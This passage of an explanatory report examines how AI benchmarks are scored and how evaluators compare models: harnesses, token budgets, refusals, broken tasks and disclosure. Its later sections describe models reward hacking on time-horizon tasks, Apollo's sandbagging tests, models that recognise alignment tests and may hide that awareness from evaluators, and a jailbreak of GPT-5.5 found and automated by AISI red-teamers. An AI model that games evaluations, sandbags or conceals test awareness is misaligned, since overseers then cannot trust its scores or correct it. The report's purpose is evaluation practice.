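The people in the comparison should also match the claim. If the worry is that a model will help novices, the owner should test novices as well as experts. A model that beats virologists on a written test almost certainly knows things a novice doesn't, but the novice still has to ask the right questions, recognise a bad answer and do the work.

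### Choosing the scoring rule

The virology test uses exact-match scoring, so a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Guessing rarely works under this rule. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000, compared with one time in four on an ordinary multiple-choice question with four options.

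The drawback is that small differences in knowledge can look large. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. It would get 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of four-statement questions right, but only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of ten-statement questions. If an owner replaced short questions with long ones, scores would fall even though the models hadn't changed.

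A small test is also imprecise. If a model gets 52 percent on 107 questions, the usual 95 percent margin of error is between nine and ten percentage points either way. The 4.4-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Beam could easily come from the choice of questions. Reflection ran each test three times, which reduces the effect of random variation in a model's answers but doesn't add questions. On all 279 questions, the margin would be about six points.

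#### Automated graders

Grading replies to AILuminate's prompts takes judgement, unlike exact-match scoring. Because each system gets 12,000 official prompts, MLCommons automated most of the grading. Several language models grade the replies like a jury, and some of them were trained on replies labelled by people. Three people labelled each of those replies, and the majority label was used. People also check a small share of the results.

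MLCommons uses several graders partly because a single one might favour systems from the company that made it. The same conflict arises in Reflection's report. To grade free-text answers on another SecureBio test, Reflection used a jury of Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which were also among the models it was comparing. A developer whose model scored poorly would have reason to complain, though this doesn't prove the results are biased.

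MLCommons also keeps secret which models do the grading. If developers knew, they could use the same models as filters in their products, blocking exactly the replies that the test would count as violations. They could then get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe system.

#### Grade boundaries

AILuminate's score is the percentage of replies that break the rules. To turn it into a grade, MLCommons mostly compares it with a reference score, which is the worse score of the two best-performing systems with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The table shows the grade boundaries and applies them to two invented reference scores.

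| Grade | Rule | If the reference breaks the rules in 2% of replies | If it improves to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of replies break the rules | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference score | At most 1% | At most 0.5% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | Between 1% and 3% | Between 0.5% and 1.5% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to less than 3 times the reference | From 3% to less than 6% | From 1.5% to less than 3% |
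| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 6% or more | 3% or more |

A chatbot that breaks the rules in 2 percent of its replies is graded Good in the third column and Fair in the fourth, although it hasn't changed. This is a sensible way to raise expectations as the technology improves, and MLCommons explains on its results page that the grades are relative. But a relative grade is a poor basis for a capability threshold or a law, because the meaning of Good depends on what other companies have released.

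The overall grade also treats all hazards alike. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to 100 of the 1,000 prompts about indiscriminate weapons and to none of the other 11,000 prompts. Its overall rate of harmful replies is 0.8 percent, which would be graded Very Good against a reference rate of 2 percent. The separate grade for weapons would probably show the problem, but a busy buyer may not look at it.

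The graders are designed to miss as few harmful replies as possible, so they often flag harmless ones. Suppose they catch every real violation but also flag 2 percent of acceptable replies. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 1 percent would then score about 3 percent, and a reference with a true rate of 2 percent would score about 4 percent. The chatbot's true rate is half the reference's, which merits a Very Good, but its measured ratio is about 0.75, so it gets a Good. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this bias largely cancels out because it also affects the reference. In this example it cancels only partly, because adding false alarms to both scores makes the two systems look more alike. Ghosh and colleagues do acknowledge that a result's margin of error can span several grades.

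A chatbot that refused every request would be graded Excellent because it would never break the rules. SecureBio's BioTIER avoids this problem by including 144 harmless requests, which it scores separately. A shared benchmark for refusals should do the same, since otherwise it rewards the developer with the least useful product.

### Checking that the score tracks the harm

A benchmark's owner can test whether its scores predict harm by comparing them with a more direct measure of that harm. For a biology knowledge test, the natural comparison is an uplift trial, which measures how much further people get on a task with a model's help than without it.

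Reflection's report compares Beam and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a question benchmark and in a planning exercise with people. On the text-only virology questions, Beam scored 52 percent and Kimi K3 scored 50.5, both more than twice the expert score. Reflection then had 20 people without a scientific education spend five hours planning a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Kimi K3 and ten using a pre-launch version of Beam. An expert graded the plans on 14 indicators, but nobody tested them in a laboratory. The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, and 17 of the 20 people scored zero.

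Two models that outscored virologists on the virology test gave most novices no measurable help, which is a good reason not to read a high score on that test as proof of danger. But Reflection's conclusion that neither model offers novices material help goes too far. No group worked without a model, so the trial couldn't measure help compared with an ordinary internet search. The task was also so hard that modest help might not have shown up. And one person using Kimi K3 scored 56. Averages hide results like this, which matter because people worry about a single capable attacker.

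Beam's low score may also reflect its refusals more than its knowledge. On BioTIER it refused 64.6 percent of the requests it should have refused, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9 percent. An owner validating a knowledge test would do better to run the trial with safeguards off.

#### General ability under another name

A safety score can also rise simply because models are getting better at everything. A stronger model reads more carefully, reasons better and knows more science, so it tends to do better on almost any test of knowledge. If a safety benchmark ranks models in the same order as a general science test, developers learn little from it, and presenting a rising score as progress in safety would be misleading. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a higher score means that a model needs stronger protections.

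Reflection's results are rough evidence that the virology test measures something that SecureBio's test of general molecular biology doesn't. Kimi K3 came first on the molecular biology test, with 59.3 percent, but several models beat it on virology. These differences are within the margin of error. Refusals follow a clearly different pattern from capability. Only three of the 13 models refused more than 36 percent of the requests they should have, and Kimi K3, which also led on a test of advanced biology, wasn't one of them. A more capable model doesn't necessarily refuse better, so a test of refusals adds information that a capability test can't supply.

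#### What a review of 210 benchmarks found

These weaknesses are common. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81 percent) tested only risks that people already understood, with triggers chosen in advance. Another 33 looked for new examples of known risks, and only two looked for risks that nobody had anticipated.

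Most benchmarks also took little account of how bad a failure would be. Pass-or-fail rates were the main or only measure in 166 of them (79 percent). Thirty-six distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Only 72 (34 percent) stated which risks they left out, even though an owner can do that in a paragraph.

The first finding is less damning than it sounds, because a fixed list of known risks makes benchmark results comparable between developers, and red-teamers can look for the unknown ones. But testing with fixed prompts underestimates how often a determined attacker would succeed. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval improved its prompts automatically and raised their success rate from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system often worked less well on another, so a fixed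 set of attacks may also happen to favour one developer's defences.

Yu and colleagues also object to treating a failure rate as the probability of harm. Suppose two chatbots each give a harmful reply to 2 percent of prompts about self-harm. If the subject comes up in one in 100 conversations with the first chatbot and one in 1,000 with the second, the first will give a harmful reply in about one conversation in 5,000 and the second in about one in 50,000. The real risk differs tenfold even though the benchmark scores are identical. Usually only the developer knows how often its users raise a subject, so a benchmark's owner needs data from the companies it is testing to make claims about real-world harm.

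### When the tasks themselves are broken

Even when the claim behind a benchmark is reasonable, the benchmark can fail because too many of its tasks don't work. This happened to SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI's coding benchmark. It tests capability rather than safety, but OpenAI uses capability results in decisions about both safety and releases.

Each task in SWE-bench Pro comes from a change that programmers made to a real software project. The model gets the project as it was before the change and a description of what to do, and hidden tests check its code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark whose questions had leaked into models' training data.

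A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Anthropic's Claude. In one task, the model had to write code that let users register on a website without an email address, but every test supplied one, so code that ignored the instruction could pass. In another, the benchmark had copied its tests from before the project's programmers fixed a mistake, so a model had to reproduce the mistake to pass.

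OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken.

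Some tests rejected correct work because they required details that the description hadn't mentioned. Others checked so little that unfinished work passed. Some descriptions left out requirements, and some pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour.

The best score, 80.3 percent, suggests a problem with the benchmark. If 30 percent of the tasks rejected correct work, a model that wrote perfect code but couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score about 70 percent. For a model to score higher, some broken tasks must have accepted bad work, or models must have got the missing details elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

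OpenAI conducted the audit and competes on this benchmark, so it has an interest in which coding tests people use. The engineers reviewed only the tasks the filter picked out, so they could have missed broken ones among the other 445. Still, the independent audit had found the same kinds of fault months earlier. A commenter on the LessWrong post, who had audited the full set, estimated that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable. That estimate is compatible with OpenAI's figure, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

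Taking tasks from existing projects is inexpensive but can introduce errors, and so can writing new ones. Experts wrote the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark built by the research organisation Epoch AI, yet Epoch's corrected version of June 2026 fixed errors in 42 percent of them. Harder questions are harder to check, and an error in a question that no model can answer may go unnoticed for a long time because nobody has a competing answer.

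### Planning for the ceiling

Even a benchmark without errors becomes less useful as models improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that models had gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, and that they now reach the ceiling within months on tests meant to be difficult for years. Some models have already reached the ceiling on part of SecureBio's range, the ten ABC-Bench tasks in which an agent designs DNA fragments. In Reflection's comparison of 13 models, three succeeded on every attempt at these tasks, and 11 solved every task at least once.

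Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of why this happens. They write a question's power to distinguish between models as

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or models have already got to know the question. The function φ is largest when difficulty and ability are equal. A question that every model gets right tells us nothing about which is best, and neither does one that every model gets wrong. As c rises, the useful questions are the hardest ones, and if one of those leaks completely, z reaches 1 and it becomes useless too.

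The owner therefore has to keep buying harder questions, which fewer and fewer people can write. Esposito and Zhang assume that each increase in difficulty adds more to the cost than the one before. They also argue that a private owner will spend too little on upkeep because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a new set of questions costs $400,000 and is worth $1 million in total to developers, regulators and the public, but the owner can recover only $300,000 in fees. The owner would lose $100,000 on the set, so it doesn't buy it, even though the total benefit would exceed the cost.

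This argument seems right but incomplete, because a safety benchmark doesn't always have to distinguish between the best models. If it is meant to show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, its questions should be about as difficult as that threshold, however capable the best models are. Such a test remains useful for smaller developers and open-weight models after the leading companies' models have all passed it, but its owner needs a harder test to measure how far past the threshold those leading models are.

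SecureBio has been building harder tests. Its World-Class Biology set has 96 questions that require written answers, and Kimi K3's best score in Reflection's comparison was 47.9 percent, which leaves plenty of room for higher scores. MLCommons instead has reserve prompts that it can rotate into AILuminate, and the benchmark's relative grades get stricter as the reference system improves.

### What rivals need from the owner

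A developer that relies on a rival's benchmark, or on one that its rivals also use, needs some assurance that the owner will deal with mistakes fairly. It first needs a way to report errors and get an answer. The commenter who audited all of SWE-bench Pro says that they reported the problems to the benchmark's public code repository and heard nothing back. An owner could promise to reply within a fixed time and publish every complaint with the decision and reasons, while keeping the test questions private. It should also accept complaints about tasks that are too lenient, which developers have little reason to report because they benefit from them.

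Owners also need to number their versions and insist that anyone who quotes a score give the version number. If SecureBio had made VCT-V2 simply by removing 43 of the 322 original questions, a model that got 52 percent of the old set right could score anywhere from 44 to 60 percent on the new one, depending on which questions were removed. The real shift would almost certainly be smaller, but readers can't know how much smaller unless the owner runs some of the same models on both versions and publishes the results.

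MLCommons has unusually strict rules about how companies publish AILuminate results. They have to give the version number and describe results from retired versions as obsolete and unfit for decisions about safety. They also can't advertise a result for a system whose weights, instructions or safety features differ from those tested. A company that breaks the rules can lose the right to use the benchmark's trademarks, and MLCommons can ban its system permanently. These rules help honest developers, who would otherwise have to compete with scores from specially prepared versions.

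When the benchmark's owner corrects the answer key, it should recalculate every affected score, including those already published in developers' system cards. Otherwise, models tested before the correction keep points that later models can't get. The owner also has to decide in advance what happens if a correction moves a model across a threshold after its release, because by then the developer will have a strong interest in the decision.

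It also helps if a benchmark's owner publishes its test's known flaws. MLCommons' contributors kept a list of problems and fixes while building the first version of its safety benchmark. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes how this list grew into BenchRisk, a register of ways a benchmark can mislead its users. For AILuminate, the register includes unsolved problems. One is that the prompts may not resemble what people really ask. The register lists three remedies for this, two of which are to take prompts from people's use of real systems, but MLCommons had adopted none of them. Developers can use a list like this to decide how much weight a score deserves, and rival owners can use it to build a better benchmark.

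Who should make these decisions remains an open question. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that people often talk about benchmarks as if they were standards, although a standard is an agreement among experts, usually approved by a recognised body. A company's benchmark may be technically excellent even if no one else has agreed to it. Abdu and Jacobs also worry that AI companies help design the tests by which the public judges them.

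AILuminate comes closer to a standard than most. Its working group was open to anyone and chose the hazards by consensus. But the group had no public comment period, and its members included employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia, so some members worked for companies whose systems the benchmark would grade. A commercial owner can keep developers out of the design, but then has to persuade them to accept rules they didn't help write. It could let developers comment on proposed changes and leave the decision to experts who work for neither the owner nor any developer.

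## Running the same test on different developers' models

Two developers can use the same benchmark questions and answer key and still produce scores that aren't comparable. Scores also depend on the harness and on how much computing the evaluator pays for. Evaluators have to decide what to do when a model cheats or refuses to answer, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Many of the best measurements of these effects come from tests of general ability, but tests of hacking or biology run in much the same way and have the same problems.

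### The harness

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark ARC Prize created. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with the other, and ARC Prize published both results on the same day.

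The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model and requires the model to write notes on anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the earlier parts of long conversations, a technique called compaction.

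| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

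Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts. The two headline scores used different settings, but this explains almost none of the gap, since at maximum effort Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 98.6 percent with the Provider Adapter. Effort greatly affected scores with the Standard harness but hardly changed them with the Provider Adapter, where Astra did better with no extra reasoning than it did at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The higher-scoring runs also cost less.

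OpenAI had already described the likely cause from tests of an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI wanted a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same explanation.

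Harness differences get lost when people repeat benchmark scores. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent. That gain is still very large, but it is 37 points smaller than the one reported.

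Improving a harness can also make an evaluator's new results no longer comparable with its earlier ones. Epoch AI warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its harness for this coding benchmark in February 2026. Epoch also uses only 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it has confirmed will run on its computers. A developer that ran all 500 would be using a slightly different test with the same name.

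### The budget

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and evaluators usually cap how many a model can use on a task. AISI, the British government institute, has a test called The Last Ones, in which a model attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test of this kind in which raising the cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the highest cap, so that result was a lower bound.

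AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could carry out the whole attack. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety.

AISI has used a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its shorter cyber tasks to keep results comparable, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. But newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a low cap can understate a strong model's lead over a weak one. AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80 percent of the time on cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. The trend over the past year's models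 was also about 60 percent steeper with the larger budget, so a regulator who saw only the results at 2.5 million tokens would underestimate how fast the models were improving.

Using more tokens helps more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran three OpenAI and three Anthropic models on five benchmarks with one shared harness. They compared scores at the token budgets evaluators usually publish with scores at much larger budgets.

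| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised to | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Working at a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

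The mathematics figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual token budgets are already large. When AISI instead raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on these benchmarks rose by about 25 percent. There is no standard correction for scores from runs with smaller token budgets.

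#### Attempts and feedback

Evaluators also choose how many answers a model may submit. McFadyen and her co-authors allowed up to 999 per run and gave credit for the best one. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised scores by 17.3 points over the models' first answers. The gain was 25.2 points when the harness gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it didn't.

Whether a model should be told if each attempt succeeded depends on the harm being tested. A hacker finds out almost immediately whether an attack has worked and can try again, but someone following bad advice about growing a virus might not find out for weeks. Giving a model unlimited attempts with feedback therefore imitates a real attacker on a hacking test, but would probably exaggerate the danger on a biology quiz. Scoring a model on its best answer can also exaggerate the danger, because a real user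 has to work out which of several answers to believe. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer instead, scores fell on most of the benchmarks.

OpenAI suggests reports should also consider the expected cost of each success. Suppose a model breaks into a system in one run out of ten and each run costs $50. An attacker would pay $500 on average for a break-in, which many criminals could afford. A rival model that succeeds half the time at $1,000 a run would score much higher, but each success would cost $2,000 on average.

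### Cheating

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

The effect was much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR doesn't consider its test reliable at such lengths, so the higher figure isn't a real estimate of what Sol can do.

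Counting every cheat as a failure can underestimate a model that could have done the work honestly. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. It scores 50 percent if cheating counts as failure and 70 percent if it counts as success. If the tasks on which it cheated are left out, the model scores 50 out of 80, or about 63 percent. The lowest figure is the safest basis for a claim about what the model reliably does. For a claim about what it might be capable of, the evaluator should fix the loophole and run those tasks again.

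How an evaluator scores cheating can also change a ranking. The news site gentic.news puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at roughly 12 hours. If that is right, GPT-5.4's time horizon was about the same when cheating counted as success and half as long when it didn't. Some models cheat far more than others, so counting cheating as success favors the models that cheat most.

Evaluators have to detect cheating before they can apply any rule about it. The *Best Practice* guidance (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, recommends cutting off internet access where a task doesn't need it and carefully isolating the test environment. It also recommends using language models to search the records for cheating and checking a sample of the models' verdicts against human judgement. If one evaluator does this and another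 doesn't, their scores aren't comparable, even if they have the same written rule. Faulty tasks make the problem worse, because a hidden solution file or a weak scoring script gives the tested model a way to cheat.

### Refusals and small samples

Suppose models A and B take a 100-question test of dangerous knowledge. A gets 62 questions right and B gets 55. The gap is 7 points, but another 100 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different gap. The usual way to estimate how different is to calculate the standard error:

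√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.07

A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the gap, so it runs from about −7 to +21 points. The result is consistent with A being far better than B or slightly worse. The evaluator would need about 380 questions to distinguish a 7-point gap from zero at the same confidence level.

The evaluator can often get a narrower interval from the same 100 questions, because both models answered all of them. Suppose A and B both got the same 50 right, A alone got another 12, and B alone another 5. Only the 17 questions on which they differed help show which model is better, and the interval calculated from those narrows to about −1 to +15, which still includes zero. Readers can do this calculation only if the evaluator publishes each model's result on each question, which it can do without revealing the questions.

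Suppose B refused 15 questions and the evaluator marked those refusals as wrong. If the evaluator excludes them instead, B's score is 55 out of 85, or 65 percent. A refused none, so its score is still 62 percent, and B now scores higher than A.

Both of B's scores are valid. The 55 percent describes what an ordinary user would get from B, including its refusals. The 65 percent is a guess at what B knows that assumes B would have done equally well on the questions it refused. That assumption may be false, because a model is most likely to refuse the most dangerous questions, and those may also be the hardest. We know only that B would have scored between 55 and 70 percent if it had answered everything.

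It helps to compare the models on the 85 questions they both attempted. If A got 10 of the other 15 right, it got 52 of the shared 85, or 61 percent, and B is ahead. If A got only 5 of the 15, it got 57 of the 85, or 67 percent, and A is ahead. The best solution is to test both models with their safeguards off, but both developers have to cooperate. If only one does, its model will look more dangerous simply because it answered more questions.

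Evaluators can also reword questions to reduce refusals, but then they should make the same effort for every model. Refusal rates can vary from day to day, so evaluators should test all the models at about the same time.

#### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that the safeguards wouldn't interfere with the tests.

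On one set of OpenAI's tests, which measured how often models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined much less often but made more mistakes. These refusals came from uncertainty rather than concern about misuse, but they create the same scoring problem. Counting only wrong answers favours Claude, while counting only right answers probably favours the OpenAI models.

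The exercise was a useful precedent because it showed that direct competitors could test each other's models and publish unflattering results. It was weaker as a comparison because each company had developed its tests while studying its own models and had an interest in how its rival did. An outside evaluator running both sets of tests on all the models would have avoided the conflict of interest, but the tests would still have been shaped by the models each company had studied.

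### Models that notice the test

A model might behave better when it detects that it is being tested. It might also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, to avoid the consequences of a high score. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by suggesting to it that a high score might lead its developer to remove the tested ability or block the model's release.

GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, scoring 100 percent on two versions of the test and 99.6 percent on a third. But according to OpenAI, Apollo read the model's written reasoning and, in 52 percent of the samples, found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test. When the model had no reason to underperform, the figure was 0 percent. The model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test, so the high scores are less reassuring.

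A low figure for test awareness isn't necessarily better. Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that less awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning could mean the model is less aware of the test, or that "this awareness is less visible to evaluators". METR (2026) also saw substantial awareness in this model. METR added that it could become more worried if future models displayed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

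This makes it very hard to compare models on their behaviour. Apollo has also tested Meta's Muse Spark for awareness, according to its *Scheming research* page. But a figure like 52 percent depends on how much of a model's reasoning the evaluator can read. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to this reasoning since GPT-5. If another developer gave only summaries, an evaluator would see fewer signs of awareness even if the model recognised the test just as often. The evaluator should at least have the same kind of access to both models before comparing the figures, though even that wouldn't reveal awareness that a model never writes down.

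### One harness for everyone, or the best for each model

An evaluator comparing models can use one harness for all of them or find the best one for each. With a single harness, a difference in scores is more likely to come from the models. But the harness may lack a feature that one model relies on, so the test can badly underestimate what that model can do. Using the best harness for each model gives a better estimate of the most it can do, which is what matters if the worry is a skilled attacker. But then a higher score may come from a better harness, or from an evaluator who spent more time on one model than on another.

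OpenAI published its playbook in May 2026, and its answer is that the choice should depend on the claim:

- To claim that a model can do something, use the strongest set-up that a capable user might reasonably build, and explain why it is realistic.
- To claim that one model is better than another, keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one harness or a fixed set chosen in advance.
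- To claim that safeguards work, use the strongest attack that a realistic opponent could mount with a stated budget.

The advice on safeguards draws on AISI's tests of GPT-5.5. AISI's red-teamers found a jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards, that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used OpenAI's Codex to build a harness that kept applying the jailbreak throughout long conversations. A test with one fixed set of prompts wouldn't have found this attack. But if evaluators design a new attack for every model, the results also depend on how well they attacked each one. Evaluators should therefore at least report the time and money they spent.

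The general advice seems right, but OpenAI's practical recommendations are more questionable. OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models in Codex as a minimum baseline, and it suggests the open-source version, Codex CLI, as an example of a harness for comparing different developers' models.

Using Codex as a baseline for OpenAI's own models is reasonable because many customers will use the models in Codex. It also guards against the kind of mistake that lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. But it benefits OpenAI too, because its models probably do better in Codex than in a bare harness, and because evaluators who build their tests around Codex make it more of an industry standard.

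Codex CLI is a worse choice for comparing OpenAI's models with their rivals. OpenAI says it trains its models to keep their reasoning and summarise long conversations the way Codex does. Anthropic and Google train theirs to work with other tools. OpenAI's models keep this advantage even though anyone can inspect and adapt Codex's open-source code.

Other evaluators have made different compromises. ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both of its harnesses, clearly labelled. It is keeping the Standard one for like-for-like comparison, and because it thinks a truly general AI should cope without special features. METR, by OpenAI's account, uses a small set of reusable harnesses for the models it reports on together, and it retested models when it moved to new software. AISI's researchers used one deliberately simple harness in their study of budgets and describe the results as a lower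 bound. They also argue that evaluators should compare models over a wide range of budgets and publish the whole curve.

The fairest approach for a commercial benchmark is probably to test every model in a neutral harness and in each developer's main harness. With one model from each of three developers, that would mean four harnesses and twelve sets of runs. ARC Prize's runs cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each, so at those prices the full comparison would cost about $200,000 to $600,000. A cheaper version would test each model only in the neutral harness and its own developer's, which halves the number of runs.

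Searching for the best set-up also uses up questions. If an evaluator tries twenty prompts and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. The International Network therefore recommends testing set-ups on one part of the benchmark and reporting results from another, with 20 to 30 percent of the questions reserved for the final result as a starting point. On a 100-question test, that could mean 25 questions and a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Small expert-written benchmarks may not have enough questions for both careful elicitation and a precise comparison.

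### What evaluators should disclose

None of the guidance published in 2026 is binding on evaluators, but there is a lot of agreement about what a good report contains. The International Network has ten members, including Britain, the United States, the European Union and Japan. Its guidance builds on a January 2026 draft from NIST, AI 800-2, which also informed the Network's three principles for designing a test: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and the evaluator should control costs.

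On comparability, the Network distinguishes between how a model produces its answers and how the evaluator marks them. The marking should always be the same for every model. The prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. For either kind of test, the Network wants evaluators to document:

- what they are trying to measure and why the benchmark measures it;
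- the version of the test and of the model;
- the prompts, the reasoning effort and any other settings, including those they tried and rejected;
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get past them;
- how many times they ran each question and how they combined the results;
- the margin of error;
- any signs in the model's answers that it recognised the test.

Evaluators should name the company that ran the model they tested. This matters most for open-weight models, which many companies offer to customers. Some of these companies run a compressed version or allow only shorter conversations, which could lower the model's score.

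The Network's guidance excludes tests of agents and of safeguards, which are the hardest to compare. It refers evaluators to NIST's draft and to METR for advice on agents. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) indicates that the Network's members plan to focus particularly on agents next. For now, OpenAI's playbook partly fills the gap by listing what evaluators should report: the harness, the budget, the number of attempts, the cost, how they checked for cheating, and whether confirmed cases changed the score.

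Unlike OpenAI's list of what to report, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), covers conflicts of interest. In it, Canada's AI safety institute asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. The institute also wants almost every evaluation to have a confidence interval. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval of 74 to 89 percent, so a rival that gets 87 may be no better.

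Templates can make all of this easier to check. The American institute has published one for evaluation reports, and STREAM covers chemical and biological tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) instead collects published results automatically, so evaluators don't have to fill in another form. Readers can then see which details are missing and whether other organisations got different scores.

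Their collection of about 50,000 results shows that practice is far from the guidance. Of these results, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, and nearly all omitted the limit on the length of the model's output. Where developers and outsiders had both reported the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6 percent of the basic details on average and developers supplied none.

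For 98.2 percent of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually have nothing to check it against. Reuel and colleagues could compare different organisations' scores for the same measure in 181 cases, and in 52 percent of these the scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold. Some of these differences must come from different harnesses, budgets or settings. But the threshold isn't adjusted for chance, and on a 100-question test a 5-point difference is well within the margin of error.

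### A checklist for reading a comparison

Before accepting that one developer's model did better than another's, a reader should check the following:

- **Questions:** Both models answered the same questions from the same version, and neither is likely to have seen the answers before.
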